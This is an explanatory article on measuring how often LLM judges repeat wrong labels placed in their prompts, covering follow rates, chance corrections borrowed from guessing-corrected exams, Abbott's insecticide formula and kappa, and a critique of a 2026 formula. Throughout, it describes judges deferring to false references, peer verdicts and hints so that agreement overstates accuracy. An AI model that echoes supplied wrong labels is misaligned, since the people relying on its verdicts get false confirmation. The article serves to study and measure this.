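# Correcting for chance when LLM judges repeat wrong labels, and comparing tasks with different numbers of labels

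## How do you measure whether a judge repeats a wrong label?

An LLM judge is a large language model that does the work of a human rater. A developer gives it instructions and an item to judge, such as a chatbot's reply or a recording of someone speaking, and it returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare systems, select training data and decide which outputs a person should look at. Some judges give scores and others choose between two candidates. The most relevant judges here pick one label from a fixed list, such as "anger", "fear", "joy" and "sadness" for the emotion in a voice. This list is the label set, and K is the number of labels in it, so K is 4 for these emotions and 2 for a yes-or-no question.

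The prompt often includes a label for the item, usually to help the judge, and this label is usually right. When it is wrong, the judge may repeat it. The supplied label may have influenced the verdict, but the judge might also have made the same mistake without it, and such coincidences are common when there are few labels to choose from. A count of repeated wrong labels is therefore not enough to measure the supplied label's influence.

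### How a label gets into the prompt

The most familiar case is question answering, where the judge typically sees a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer that the dataset treats as correct, and decides whether the candidate matches the reference. References can be wrong because facts change or dataset builders make mistakes. The judge can also produce the faulty reference itself. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a method in which the judge first answers the question and then grades other answers against its own. The method helped when the judge knew the answer, but a judge that had answered wrongly marked down candidates that may have been right. The reference can also be a plain label. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026), Park, Chan and colleagues gave audio models a label for the clip they had to classify.

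A label can also come from another model earlier in the pipeline. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) describes a setup for tutoring transcripts in which one model labels each thing the tutor wrote and adds a short justification. A different model then checks the label against the rubric and answers "retain" or "revise". This format makes repeating the label easier than changing it, since only a change requires a reason.

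The remaining source of wrong labels is earlier verdicts. They stay in the prompt when a judge re-examines a revised item, and they come from other judges when several models debate a case. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed wrong earlier verdicts to a judge that checks messages for compliance. Some systems also retrieve similar past cases and show the judge their outcomes. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that, when a quarter of the stored outcomes were flipped at random, the labels shown moved new decisions by 15.7 percentage points by its measure, with an interval from 5.7 to 28.3. In this case the wrong label belongs to a different item, so the judge isn't strictly repeating it, but the error still carries over to the new verdict.

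### Why it matters

People add a judge to a pipeline to get a second opinion. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 items correctly, and a judge that can't see those labels is right on 70% of items. On the items the classifier got wrong, the judge makes the same mistake 15% of the time. If the two agree on 56 correct labels and 3 wrong ones, an agreed label is right about 95% of the time. If the judge instead sees the classifier's labels, it might confirm 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Agreement then rises from 59 items to 80, but 8 of the agreed labels are wrong, so an agreed label is right only 90% of the time. A judge that always copied the classifier would agree on all 100 items, and the agreed labels would be right 80% of the time, the same as the classifier alone.

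Judges' errors are correlated even when nobody shows them a label. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran five open models with two prompt styles each, which gave ten judges, and found an average correlation ρ of 0.206 between the errors of two judges. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which equals n when errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide completely. The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. This figure measures how much independent information the votes carry, but they warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a larger loss with nine models from seven families. Their errors on a task with three labels had an average correlation of 0.391, which left 2.18 effective votes.

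Judges therefore repeat some wrong labels even when the prompt contains no label. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one automated scorer got 92 items of a health benchmark wrong, and three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time. The paper's baseline for such repeats was 27.5%, so the 55.8% alone would overstate the agreement specific to these systems by a factor of about two. Likewise, when a judge has a wrong label in its prompt, the raw repetition rate overstates the label's effect.

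### Running the test

The test uses items whose true labels are known, ideally with the same number of items for each label. The tester then supplies a wrong label for each item. A simple way to choose the wrong labels is a fixed permutation that maps no label to itself. For example, anger becomes fear, fear becomes joy, joy becomes sadness and sadness becomes anger. On a balanced set, this supplies each label equally often. If the tester always supplied "joy" as the wrong label, a judge that answered "joy" to everything would match the supplied label every time, even if it ignored the prompt. With the permutation and a balanced set, the same judge would match on only a quarter of the items.

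A permutation has a weakness too, since it ties each true label to a single wrong one, and a judge may accept some wrong labels more readily because they are easier to confuse with the true one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference whatever they believed themselves. On a set of general-knowledge questions, one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, graded 92.8% of answers as instructed when the false reference was plausible, but only 64.2% when it was a random name of the right type, such as a person who had never played football in a question about goalkeepers. Whether following a false reference is an error depends on the instructions, and in this study the error was ignoring it. A tester who worries about the pairing can run a second permutation, or draw each item's wrong label at random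 and keep the draw fixed across runs.

Each item then goes to the judge several times, once with the correct label. If accuracy is higher with the correct label than without a label, the judge uses supplied labels, and a low rate of repeating wrong ones means that it checks them. If accuracy is the same, the judge may be overlooking the label, and a low rate of repeating wrong ones is not evidence of good judgement.

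Another run supplies no label but must otherwise match the others. This is difficult when the supplied label is an earlier verdict, because asking a judge to look again can be enough to change its answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) shows this for a panel of judges that debate. One round of debate raised unanimity from about 40% to 93.7%. Asking each judge for a second careful look, without telling it anything about its peers, produced 79.6% of that rise. Showing the judges invented peer verdicts that carried no information about the case produced 67.9% of it. Unanimity is a different outcome from repeating a wrong label, but the same precaution applies. If the prompt with a label includes "please reconsider", the prompt without one should include it too.

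The wrong label should also appear in more than one place, because a judge may resist it in one position and repeat it in another. Park and colleagues put the same label before the question, after it, in the system instruction (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) and in a hint inside the rubric. The label's wording should vary too, since it may also affect the result. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a classifier estimated how likely each answer was to endorse a falsehood. The mean estimate was 0.142 when models answered with no peers, 0.255 when all their peers were wrong, and 0.397 when the wrong peers also carried a label of authority. With one run per condition and four positions for the wrong label, the test takes six runs, or 600 calls for 100 items. Testing the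 correct label in the same four positions raises the total to nine runs.

Some outputs will contain no readable label because they are empty, are refusals, or name none of the options. The tester has to choose a rule for these in advance, and published studies use different ones. Park and colleagues count an unreadable output as not following. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, excludes such outputs from the calculation. Kohli assigns them a label at random. The choice hardly matters when few outputs are unreadable, as in Kohli's data, where fewer than 0.1% of judgements were affected. It matters a lot if only 10 of 100 outputs are readable and 4 of those repeat the wrong label. The rate is then 0.40 if the unreadable outputs are excluded and 0.04 if they count as not following. With four labels and random assignment, 22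 or 23 of the 90 unreadable outputs would be expected to match the wrong label by chance, giving a rate near 0.27. No rule makes the rate reliable when so few outputs are readable, so the share of readable outputs should be reported with it.

### Four rates from one hundred items

The main quantity is the follow rate:

F = Pr(judge's answer = supplied label, given that the supplied label is wrong)

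F is 0 for a judge that never repeats a wrong label and 1 for a judge that always does. Park and colleagues call F the reference-follow rate, and *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* calls the equivalent for multiple-choice questions the raw misleading cue adoption rate.

The run without a label gives two more rates. The own error rate e is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in this run. The no-label rate b is the share of items on which the judge gives the same wrong label that the other run supplies. The judge has not seen that label, but the tester knows it from the permutation. The rate b cannot exceed e, because every answer counted in b is also an error counted in e. With two labels the rates are equal, because each item has only one wrong label.

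The flip rate is the share of items judged correctly without a supplied label that change to the wrong label when the prompt contains it. Calculating it requires the judge's answer to each item both with and without the supplied label.

This invented example has 100 clips, 25 for each of four emotions. The rows group the clips by the judge's answer without a label, and the columns group them by its answer when the prompt supplied a wrong label.

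| Without a label | Correct with wrong label supplied | Gives the supplied wrong label | Gives another wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 21 | 3 | 70 |
| Gives that same wrong label | 1 | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Gives another wrong label | 1 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 48 | 40 | 12 | 100 |

Unaided, the judge gets 30 of 100 clips wrong, so e = 0.30. On 15 of those 30, its answer matches the label the permutation assigned, so b = 0.15. With the wrong label in the prompt, it gives that label on 40 clips, so F = 0.40. Of the 70 clips it had right, 21 changed to the supplied label, so the flip rate is 21/70 = 0.30. If the run with correct labels gives 90 correct answers, up from 70, the judge is clearly using the labels.

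In 13 of the 40 repeats, the judge gave the same wrong answer without seeing the label, and nothing in the data ties these to the label. In 21, it switched from a correct answer to the wrong label. In the other 6, it switched from a different wrong answer, which doesn't change its accuracy but makes it agree with the label. F therefore includes repeats that would have happened anyway. The flip rate leaves out the 6 switches between wrong answers, although the label may well have influenced them.

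*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* prefers the conditional measure for its own question because the raw rate can overstate how often a hint makes a model abandon its answer. *MisleadQA* (2026), which puts misleading passages in front of models, also prefers a conditional measure, which it calls the lure rate. This is the right choice for finding out how many correct answers a wrong label overturns, but it has drawbacks for comparing judges. The flip rate of a judge that gets 90% of items right unaided is measured on a different and probably harder set of items than that of a judge that gets 40% right.

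*MisleadQA* decides from a single response whether a model could answer an item, but a model may get one response right by luck. Judges also change their answers from run to run. In the study of retrieved cases, repeating the same procedure changed 14.7% of decisions. Some of the 21 flips above could therefore be ordinary instability, and a second run without labels would show how many. If that run moved 3 of the 70 correct clips to the same wrong label, about 0.04 of the 0.30 flip rate would be unrelated to the prompt.

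### Why accuracy cannot stand in for F

It is tempting to skip all this and report how accurate the judge remains when the label is wrong. Every readable answer is correct, a repeat of the supplied label, or some other wrong label, so the three shares add up to 1:

accuracy + F + share of other wrong labels = 1

Accuracy determines F when there are two labels, because the last share is then zero, but with three or more labels it only sets an upper limit on F. The judge in the table has an accuracy of 0.48, which is compatible with any F from 0 to 0.52.

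A second judge might also fall from 70 correct answers to 48, but give the supplied label on 14 clips and some other wrong label on 38. Its F of 0.14 would be no higher than the rate at which the first judge gave those labels before they were supplied. The longer prompt may have confused the second judge, but there is no sign that it copies. A tester who saw only the drop in accuracy would treat both judges as equally suggestible.

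The reverse also happens. Without a label in the prompt, a weak judge might get 48 of 100 clips right, give the assigned wrong label on 17, and give some other wrong label on 35. With the wrong label in the prompt, it might still get 48 right but give the supplied label on 45 and another wrong label on 7. Its accuracy is unchanged, but 45 of its 52 errors now agree with the upstream classifier, and anyone who treats agreement as confirmation will accept them.

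### A version in which the truth is a tie

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar test on judges that compare two summaries of a document. To keep quality out of the comparison, they had the same language model write both summaries, then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by a traditional extractive program, which builds a summary from the source's sentences. The right verdict on most pairs is a tie. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Differences between the texts therefore can't easily explain a consistent preference for the summary that a label favours.

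The paper's measure, the label-directed shift, is the share of verdicts for the label-favoured side when labels are visible, minus that share when they are hidden, with negative results set to zero. In the terms used here it is F − b, with "this summary is better" in place of the wrong label. Five open models judged 1,000 pairs. When the prompt asked only for a verdict and the summary labelled as a language model's was the favoured one, the shift ranged from 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.51 for Gemma-2-9B (the printed counts for Gemma would give 0.46). Asking the judges to reason through a list of criteria first raised the shift to between 0.55 and 0.71. A stricter procedure, in which the judge had to write down its evidence and could not alter it before scoring, kept the shift at 0.01 or less.

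The paper's other conditions make these numbers weaker evidence of label-following than they appear. If the judges were following the labels, swapping the labels should have swapped their preferences, but under the simple prompt all five moved away from the newly favoured side, by 0.21 to 0.25. Uninformative badges also pushed four of the five judges towards the side that the original labels had favoured, by 0.18 to 0.49. When the two candidates were identical texts with different labels, the judges still called a tie in 976 to 987 cases out of 1,000. One reading is that labels of any kind affect a judge's choice when it has to choose between near-equal candidates, and that what the labels mean matters less than the headline shifts suggest. The study reports no confidence intervals and no repeat runs with other random seeds, so it cannot settle the point, but its results do show why a test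 needs more than one labelled condition.

The study also shows a problem with plain subtraction. With labels visible, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B both chose the favoured summary on all 1,000 pairs, so neither could have followed the labels more often. Their shifts still differ (0.45 for Mistral and 0.49 for Zephyr) because, with the labels hidden, Mistral already chose that summary on 55% of pairs and Zephyr on 51%.

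### The same F with 3 labels and with 20

Comparing F is harder when the tasks have different numbers of labels, because some repeats would have happened without the supplied label, and how many depends on the judge and the items as well as on K. Suppose one judge sorts messages into 3 categories and another sorts them into 20, and both have F = 0.40. A judge that picked labels at random would match the supplied one on about 33% of items with 3 labels and 5% with 20, so 0.40 would be slightly above chance in the first task and eight times chance in the second. A very accurate judge, however, rarely gives a wrong label unaided, even with only 3 to choose from, so for that judge 0.40 would be a large effect. With 20 labels, a pair that judges often confuse can produce many repeats even when the prompt contains no label. Finding out which of the two judges relies more on the label it is shown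 therefore requires subtracting from each F the rate of repeats that would have happened anyway.

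## How does a correction for chance work?

The correction subtracts the expected repeats from F, then divides this shift by the largest shift the judge could have shown. The division is needed because a judge that makes many of the same mistakes unaided cannot shift as far. In the test with labelled summaries, subtraction alone gave Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B different shifts, 0.45 and 0.49, although neither could have followed the labels more often. After the division, both score 1. A simple model of how a judge arrives at an answer explains the division.

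### A judge that adopts the label or ignores it

Suppose that the judge does one of two things with each wrong label. With probability a it adopts the label, whatever the item contains. Otherwise it answers as it would have without the label, and it then still gives that label with probability c, the chance level. The follow rate adds the adoptions and the coincidences:

F = a + (1 − a)c

Moving c to the left gives F − c = a(1 − c), and so

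a = (F − c) / (1 − c)

This is the corrected follow rate. It can also be derived from the items on which the judge does not repeat the label. This happens only when the judge ignores the label and also chooses a different one, so 1 − F = (1 − a)(1 − c). The correction therefore divides the share of items on which the judge did not repeat the label, 1 − F, by 1 − c.

In the earlier example of 100 clips, F was 0.40 and the no-label rate b was 0.15. With b as the chance level, a is 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. Under this model, the judge adopted the label on about 29 clips and ignored it on 71, but gave the supplied label anyway on about 11 of those 71. Plain subtraction gives 25 clips instead of 29. On the other 4, the judge adopted the label but would have given the same answer without it. Nobody can identify these 4 clips in the data, and their number follows only from the model.

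A tester who has the judge's answer to each clip with and without the label can check the model against the rest of the table. If the judge adopts 29% of labels regardless of the clip, about 21 of its 70 correct answers should change to the supplied label, and 21 did. About 4 of the 15 wrong answers that differed from the supplied label should also change to it, and 6 did. The model fits the other cases less well. Three correct answers changed to a wrong label other than the supplied one, and the judge changed its answer on 2 of the 15 clips where it had already given the supplied label. Neither should happen if the judge repeats its earlier answer whenever it ignores the label, though ordinary instability between runs could explain so few cases.

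### What the model takes for granted

In this model, the judge either copies the label in the prompt or ignores it. A real judge may instead treat the label as one piece of evidence, so that "fear" in the prompt settles a close call between fear and sadness but changes nothing when the speaker is plainly cheerful. In that case, a is the rate at which an all-or-nothing copier would have to copy to produce the same F, not the share of cases in which the judge gave up its own judgement.

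The model also assumes that the label affects the answer in no other way. This assumption fails if the longer prompt confuses the judge or if the judge tends to avoid supplied labels. In the second case, F can fall below c, and the formula then gives a negative number, as low as −c/(1 − c) when F is 0. Since a is a probability, a negative value means that the model doesn't fit, c is too high, or the sample is too small to tell.

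The formula also assumes, less obviously, that whether a judge adopts the label is unrelated to its chance of giving that label anyway. Suppose a judge is sure of 60 clips out of 100 and unsure of 40. Without the label in the prompt, it gets the 60 right and gives the assigned wrong label on 15 of the 40, so c is 0.15. With the label in the prompt, it keeps its answers on the 60, adopts the label on 30 of the 40 at random, and answers the other 10 as before, giving the assigned label by chance on about 4 of them. F is then about 0.34 and the formula gives 0.22, although the judge adopted the label on 0.30 of the clips.

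The size of this error has an exact expression. If the probability of adopting and the probability of a coincidence vary from item to item, then

F = a + (1 − a)c − cov

where a and c are now averages over the items and cov is the covariance between the two probabilities. The formula therefore falls short of the true a by cov/(1 − c), which is 0.08 in this example. The covariance is probably positive for many judges. In the experiment with false reference answers, one judge graded by a plausible falsehood far more often than by a random name, and a plausible wrong label is also one that a judge is more likely to choose by itself. When that happens, the corrected rate understates how often the judge adopts what it sees.

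Finally, the tester needs the right c. The algebra is the same whether c comes from counting the labels or from a run without them, so the tester has to choose between the two on other grounds.

### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Examiners met the same problem when multiple-choice tests came into wide use, since candidates could pick up marks by guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the reasoning behind the original remedy. A candidate either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. With four options, a guesser gets about one item right for every three wrong, so the examiner takes off one point for every three wrong answers. With K options, R right answers and W wrong ones,

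score = R − W/(K − 1)

In one of Frary's examples, a candidate takes a test of 50 items with five options each, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The 12 wrong answers suggest 15 guesses, of which 3 were lucky, so the corrected score is 25 − 3 = 22.

If the candidate leaves nothing blank and gets a share p of the items right, the score per item is p − (1 − p)/(K − 1). This rearranges to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), the corrected follow rate with c = 1/K. Dividing by K − 1 in the examiners' version converts the number of wrong guesses into the expected number of lucky correct guesses. The chance level is still 1/K, not 1/(K − 1).

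In the exam formula, a is the share of answers the candidate knows, and the rest are treated as blind guesses. For a judge, a is the share of labels it adopts, and the rest come from its own judgement of the item, which is usually much better than a guess. The assumption of blind guessing, already doubtful for candidates, is therefore more doubtful for judges.

Psychometricians did doubt the know-or-guess assumption. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible", although he proposed another assumption under which formula scoring was clearly better than counting right answers. The *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from the Educational Testing Service, lists partial knowledge, habits of choosing certain positions and the ability to rule out options among the things that weaken the model. In Frary's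 example, a candidate who can eliminate one of four options on 15 items, and guesses among the rest, can expect 5 right and 10 wrong. The formula gives this candidate 1⅔ points, not 0. LLM judges rule out options too. A judge that narrows eight emotions to three and picks among them at random has a one-in-three chance of giving the supplied label if it is among the three and no chance otherwise, so the chance is not 1/8 for any single clip.

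Frary also points out that when nobody leaves an item blank, the correction is a linear transformation of the number of correct answers, so it changes the scores but not the order of the candidates. Likewise, if six judges choose from the same eight labels on a single task and the tester computes the chance level from K, each judge's corrected rate is the same linear function of F, and the judge with the highest F still ranks first. A count-based correction can change a ranking only if the ranking mixes tasks with different numbers of labels.

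In some tasks, the list of options varies from item to item. Frary's solution for exams is to score each item separately, using that item's own K, with 1 for a right answer, −1/(K − 1) for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. A tester can score judges the same way, giving 1 for each repeat of the supplied label and −1/(K − 1) for any other answer, and then average the scores. This average estimates a if the two-part model holds with c = 1/K on each item and a is the same for all items.

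Researchers now apply the know-or-guess split to language models as well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) divides a model's correct answers on multiple-choice benchmarks into known ones and lucky guesses. On this split, a model with 70% accuracy is counted as knowing 60% of the answers if there are four options and 67% if there are ten. The paper uses the split to derive a ceiling on how well agreement can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It tests the ceiling on two benchmarks, one with four options and one with ten, and all sixteen combinations of model and benchmark stayed under it. This is weak support for the assumption that models either know or guess, because results can stay under a ceiling for many other reasons. The paper notes that partial knowledge would lower the ceiling.

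### Insects that would have died anyway

The correction closest to a test with and without labels comes from pest control. Some insects that die after being sprayed with poison would have died anyway, so researchers keep an untreated group for comparison. Abbott's formula, from *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (Abbott, 1925), subtracts the share of insects alive in the treated group from the share alive in the untreated group, then divides the result by the share alive in the untreated group.

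If 15% of the insects die without the poison and 40% die with it, survival falls from 85% to 60%, and the poison's effectiveness is 25/85, or about 29%. The numbers and formula are the same as in the 100-clip example, with deaths in place of repeats. The formula assumes that the poison is equally likely to kill an insect that was about to die and a healthy one. For the judge, the same assumption is that it is equally likely to adopt the wrong label whether or not it was about to make that mistake anyway.

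Abbott's chance level comes from an experiment, so this report calls his correction measured-baseline and the examiners' correction count-based. A measured chance level is itself uncertain. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, describe the formula as a standard in such tests. They object, however, that researchers commonly corrected the average response but reported the variance of the uncorrected response, which made the result look more reliable than it was.

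### Agreement between two raters

Most people in language technology know the formula from a different setting, in which two people label the same items and a researcher wants to know how far they agree. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, write the best-known coefficients in one form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

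The coefficients differ only in the expected agreement, because they estimate the probability of each label differently. The rest of the calculation is the same. For each label, the probability that one rater gives it is multiplied by the probability that the other does, and the products are added up. This treats the raters' choices as independent under chance.

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed the coefficient S in 1954. It treats every label as equally likely, so with K labels the agreement expected by chance is K × (1/K)², or 1/K. Scott's pi (1955) instead uses label frequencies pooled from both raters, while Cohen's kappa (1960) uses each rater's own frequencies.

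In Artstein and Poesio's example, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so the observed agreement is 0.70. One of them calls 30 utterances statements and the other 40. Expected agreement is 0.50 for S and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 for kappa. For pi, which uses the pooled frequencies of 0.35 and 0.65, it is 0.545. The results are S = 0.40, kappa = 0.35 and pi = 0.34.

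The gap becomes much larger when one label dominates. Suppose both people call 95% of utterances statements and agree on 90% of them. Kappa's expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is slightly negative, at −0.05, while S is 0.80. Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, is 0.89 because its expected agreement falls as one label becomes more common. *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that retrieve documents before answering, reports both kappa and AC1 for the agreement between automated and human ratings, because most ratings on two of its measures are positive and the coefficients were likely to diverge there.

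Kappa can also be derived from a model of guessing. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which concerns forensic firearms examiners, describes an observer who sees some cases perfectly and guesses on the others, using each category as often as it really occurs. Kappa then equals the share of cases on which the observer did not guess. In the paper's example, an observed agreement of 0.88 and an expected agreement of 0.42 give a kappa of 0.79. The algebra is the same for a judge and a supplied label. However, the paper cautions that real judgement comes in "all shades of gray" between guessing and perfect perception.

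Scott criticized S because anyone can raise it by adding categories that no rater uses, according to Warrens (2012) in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*. This matters when comparing label sets of different sizes. With an observed agreement of 0.40 and four labels, S is 0.20. Adding four labels that nobody chooses would raise it to 0.31, even though the answers stay the same. Warrens also cites a later author, De Mast, who considers the criticism misguided.

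In 1981 Brennan and Prediger proposed a rule for choosing between kappa and S. As Warrens explains it, kappa suits studies in which the raters know beforehand how often each category should occur. If either rater is free to use the categories in any proportion, expected agreement should be 1/K, which turns kappa into S. A judge is normally free in this sense, because the tester fixes how often each wrong label appears in the prompts but nobody tells the judge how often to answer "anger". Under this rule, S is therefore the better choice, although the rule was meant for agreement between raters, not the effect of one rating on another.

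### Why balanced labels make kappa equal to S

In a test of repeated wrong labels, the tester can avoid this choice by supplying every label equally often. Treat the supplied label as one rater and the judge as the other, so that their observed agreement is F. Let pₖ be the share of items for which the tester supplies label k, and qₖ the share on which the judge answers k. Kappa's expected agreement is the sum of pₖqₖ over all the labels. If each label appears equally often in the prompts, every pₖ is 1/K, and

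expected agreement = (1/K)(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K) = 1/K

because the judge's shares add up to 1. The judge's preferences drop out. A judge that answers "anger" on 70% of clips and each of three other emotions on 10% has an expected agreement of 0.25 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25, exactly like a judge that uses the four labels equally. Kappa and S therefore coincide, and at F = 0.40 both are 0.20.

Kappa and S can differ widely when the supplied labels are unbalanced. If the tester also supplied "anger" on 70% of clips and each other label on 10%, kappa's expected agreement would be 0.70² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.52. The same F of 0.40 would then give a kappa of −0.25, while S would stay at 0.20. Park and colleagues used a fixed permutation on a balanced set in their speech tests, which prevents this difference.

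The result does not hold for Scott's pi, which pools the judge's label frequencies with those of the supplied labels. For the judge that favours "anger", pi's expected agreement with balanced labels is about 0.32 and its value is 0.12. The result also holds only if every item has a readable answer. If a tenth of the outputs contain no label and the tester counts them as not following the supplied label, the judge's label shares add up to 0.9 and kappa's expected agreement falls to 0.9/K.

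With balanced labels, kappa's chance rate is 1/K, the rate at which answers unrelated to the supplied labels would match them. Balance doesn't show whether 1/K is a sensible baseline when every supplied label is wrong and the judge can hear the clip.

### The 2026 formula for judges

Park and colleagues use the same form with a different count. They give the chance level for a task with K labels as 1/(K − 1) and define the chance-normalised rate as

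max(0, (F − 1/(K − 1)) / (1 − 1/(K − 1)))

The "max" sets negative results to zero, which hides how far below the assumed chance level a judge fell. The study presents the rate as comparable between attributes with different numbers of labels. Its attributes are emotion, with eight labels and a chance level of 0.14, and language, with four labels and a chance level of 0.33.

A judge would reach 1/(K − 1) on average if it never gave the correct label and spread its answers evenly over the wrong ones. It would average 1/K if it spread its answers evenly over all the labels, including the correct one. The table applies both chance levels to F = 0.40 and leaves negative values as they are.

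| Number of labels, K | Chance level 1/(K − 1) | Corrected rate | Chance level 1/K | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

With three labels, the choice between 1/K and 1/(K − 1) determines whether the judge appears to follow wrong labels at all. With four labels, using 1/K instead of 1/(K − 1) doubles the result, and with twenty, the results are the same to two decimal places. Using 1/(K − 1) gives the same result as using 1/K for a task with one fewer label, so −0.20 and 0.10 each appear twice in the table. For example, 1/(K − 1) for four labels and 1/K for three labels both equal 1/3.

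The gap between them is (1 − F) / ((K − 1)(K − 2)). It is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of labels, and it shrinks as F approaches 1. At F = 0.90, the gap is only 0.05 with three labels and less than 0.02 with four. The choice of count therefore matters most for judges with low or moderate follow rates on short label lists.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

With two labels, 1/(K − 1) equals 1, so the denominator of the 2026 formula is zero and the corrected rate is undefined for every F. Each item has only one wrong label, so a judge that gave only wrong labels would match the supplied one every time. The formula uses that match rate as the chance level, which is therefore already 100%. Park and colleagues did not encounter this problem because they applied the formula only to tasks with four and eight labels, but many judges give two-way verdicts, such as "retain" or "revise".

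With two labels, the 1/K version still works and becomes 2F − 1. This is the "right minus wrong" rule that examiners used for two-choice tests, divided by the number of items. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on such tests, notes that zero is the most probable score for someone who only guesses, but most guessers will score something else. Its main remedy was to add more items. A measured baseline also works with two labels, as long as the judge gets some items right without a label. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of items without a label and on 40% with one, the corrected rate is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33.

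A tester who applies the 2026 formula to two-way verdicts may not notice the division by zero, because some numerical software does not stop when it happens. The software returns minus infinity for every F below 1, and the "max" then turns this into 0. A judge that repeated 99% of wrong verdicts would therefore appear to repeat them no more often than chance.

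## Which chance level is right for a wrong label?

The corrected follow rate depends on c, the rate at which the judge would give the assigned wrong label if it ignored the label in its prompt. A tester can estimate c in four ways. Two need only the number of labels, the third also needs the judge's own error rate, and the fourth needs the judge's answers to the same items without a label in the prompt.

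### The judge behind each chance level

A chance level of 1/K describes a judge that guesses evenly among all K labels, as if the recording were silent. With four labels, this judge is wrong on 75% of items on average.

Park and colleagues don't derive their chance level of 1/(K − 1), but they probably chose it because the supplied label is one of K − 1 wrong labels. That level is right only for a judge that is wrong on every item, and a judge could hardly do that without knowing the right answers and avoiding them.

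A more realistic judge is wrong on a share e of items and spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels. One error in K − 1 then falls on the assigned label, which gives

c = e / (K − 1)

Both counts are special cases of this formula: c is 1/K when e is (K − 1)/K, the error rate of blind guessing, and 1/(K − 1) when e is 1. A tester who uses either count therefore assumes an error rate, usually a very high one, instead of using the real one from the run without a label.

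The choice of chance level makes a large difference for accurate judges. Suppose a judge chooses among four emotions, is wrong on 2% of clips unaided, and repeats the wrong label on 30% of clips when the prompt contains it. Its chance level is 0.02/3, or about 0.007, and its corrected rate is 0.30, since hardly any of the repeats are coincidences. With a chance level of 1/K, the corrected rate falls to 0.07. With 1/(K − 1), it is −0.05, which the 2026 formula reports as 0. With three labels, a judge that is always right unaided could copy half of all wrong labels and still score 0 under the 2026 formula.

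The fourth candidate is the no-label rate b, which requires no assumption about how the judge spreads its errors. It equals e times the share of unaided errors in which the judge chose the assigned label. In the example of 100 clips, the judge made 30 errors and chose the assigned label in half of them, so b was 0.15, while e/(K − 1) was only 0.10. At F = 0.40, the corrected rate is 0.29 with b, 0.33 with e/(K − 1), 0.20 with 1/K and 0.10 with 1/(K − 1).

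The level 1/(K − 1) does suit another quantity, the share of the judge's errors that match the supplied label. In the same example, 15 of 30 errors (50%) matched that label when it was not in the prompt, and 40 of 52 (77%) matched when it was. If errors were spread evenly, 33% would match. This share covers only the items the judge got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many errors the label caused.

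### Making the errors even by design

Judges rarely spread their errors evenly, but a tester can keep this from affecting the chance level by drawing each item's wrong label at random from the K − 1 available. Whatever mistake the judge makes on an item, the drawn label has a 1/(K − 1) chance of matching it. The expected value of b is then e/(K − 1), even if the judge always confuses fear with sadness.

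A single fixed permutation does not guarantee this, but running all K − 1 shifts of the label list does. Each unaided error then matches the assigned label in exactly one shift, so the average of b over the shifts is exactly e/(K − 1). Neither remedy is available when the wrong label comes from an upstream classifier or an earlier verdict.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a random draw on twelve reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. The models answered 498 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong option. Young's influence rate is the share of hinted runs in which the model switched from a different answer to the hinted one. This excludes cases where the model had already chosen the hinted option without a hint, but Young does not correct the rate for random changes.

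One of the models, MiniMax-M2.5, got 86.8% of questions right without a hint, so e/(K − 1) is about 0.04. It moved to the hinted answer in 20.2% of runs (its influence rate). Even if it also kept every wrong answer that happened to match the hint, its follow rate would be just under 0.25. Both count-based corrections would therefore put it at or below chance, despite the hint's influence. With e/(K − 1), its corrected rate would be about 0.21.

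### A compliance judge with three labels

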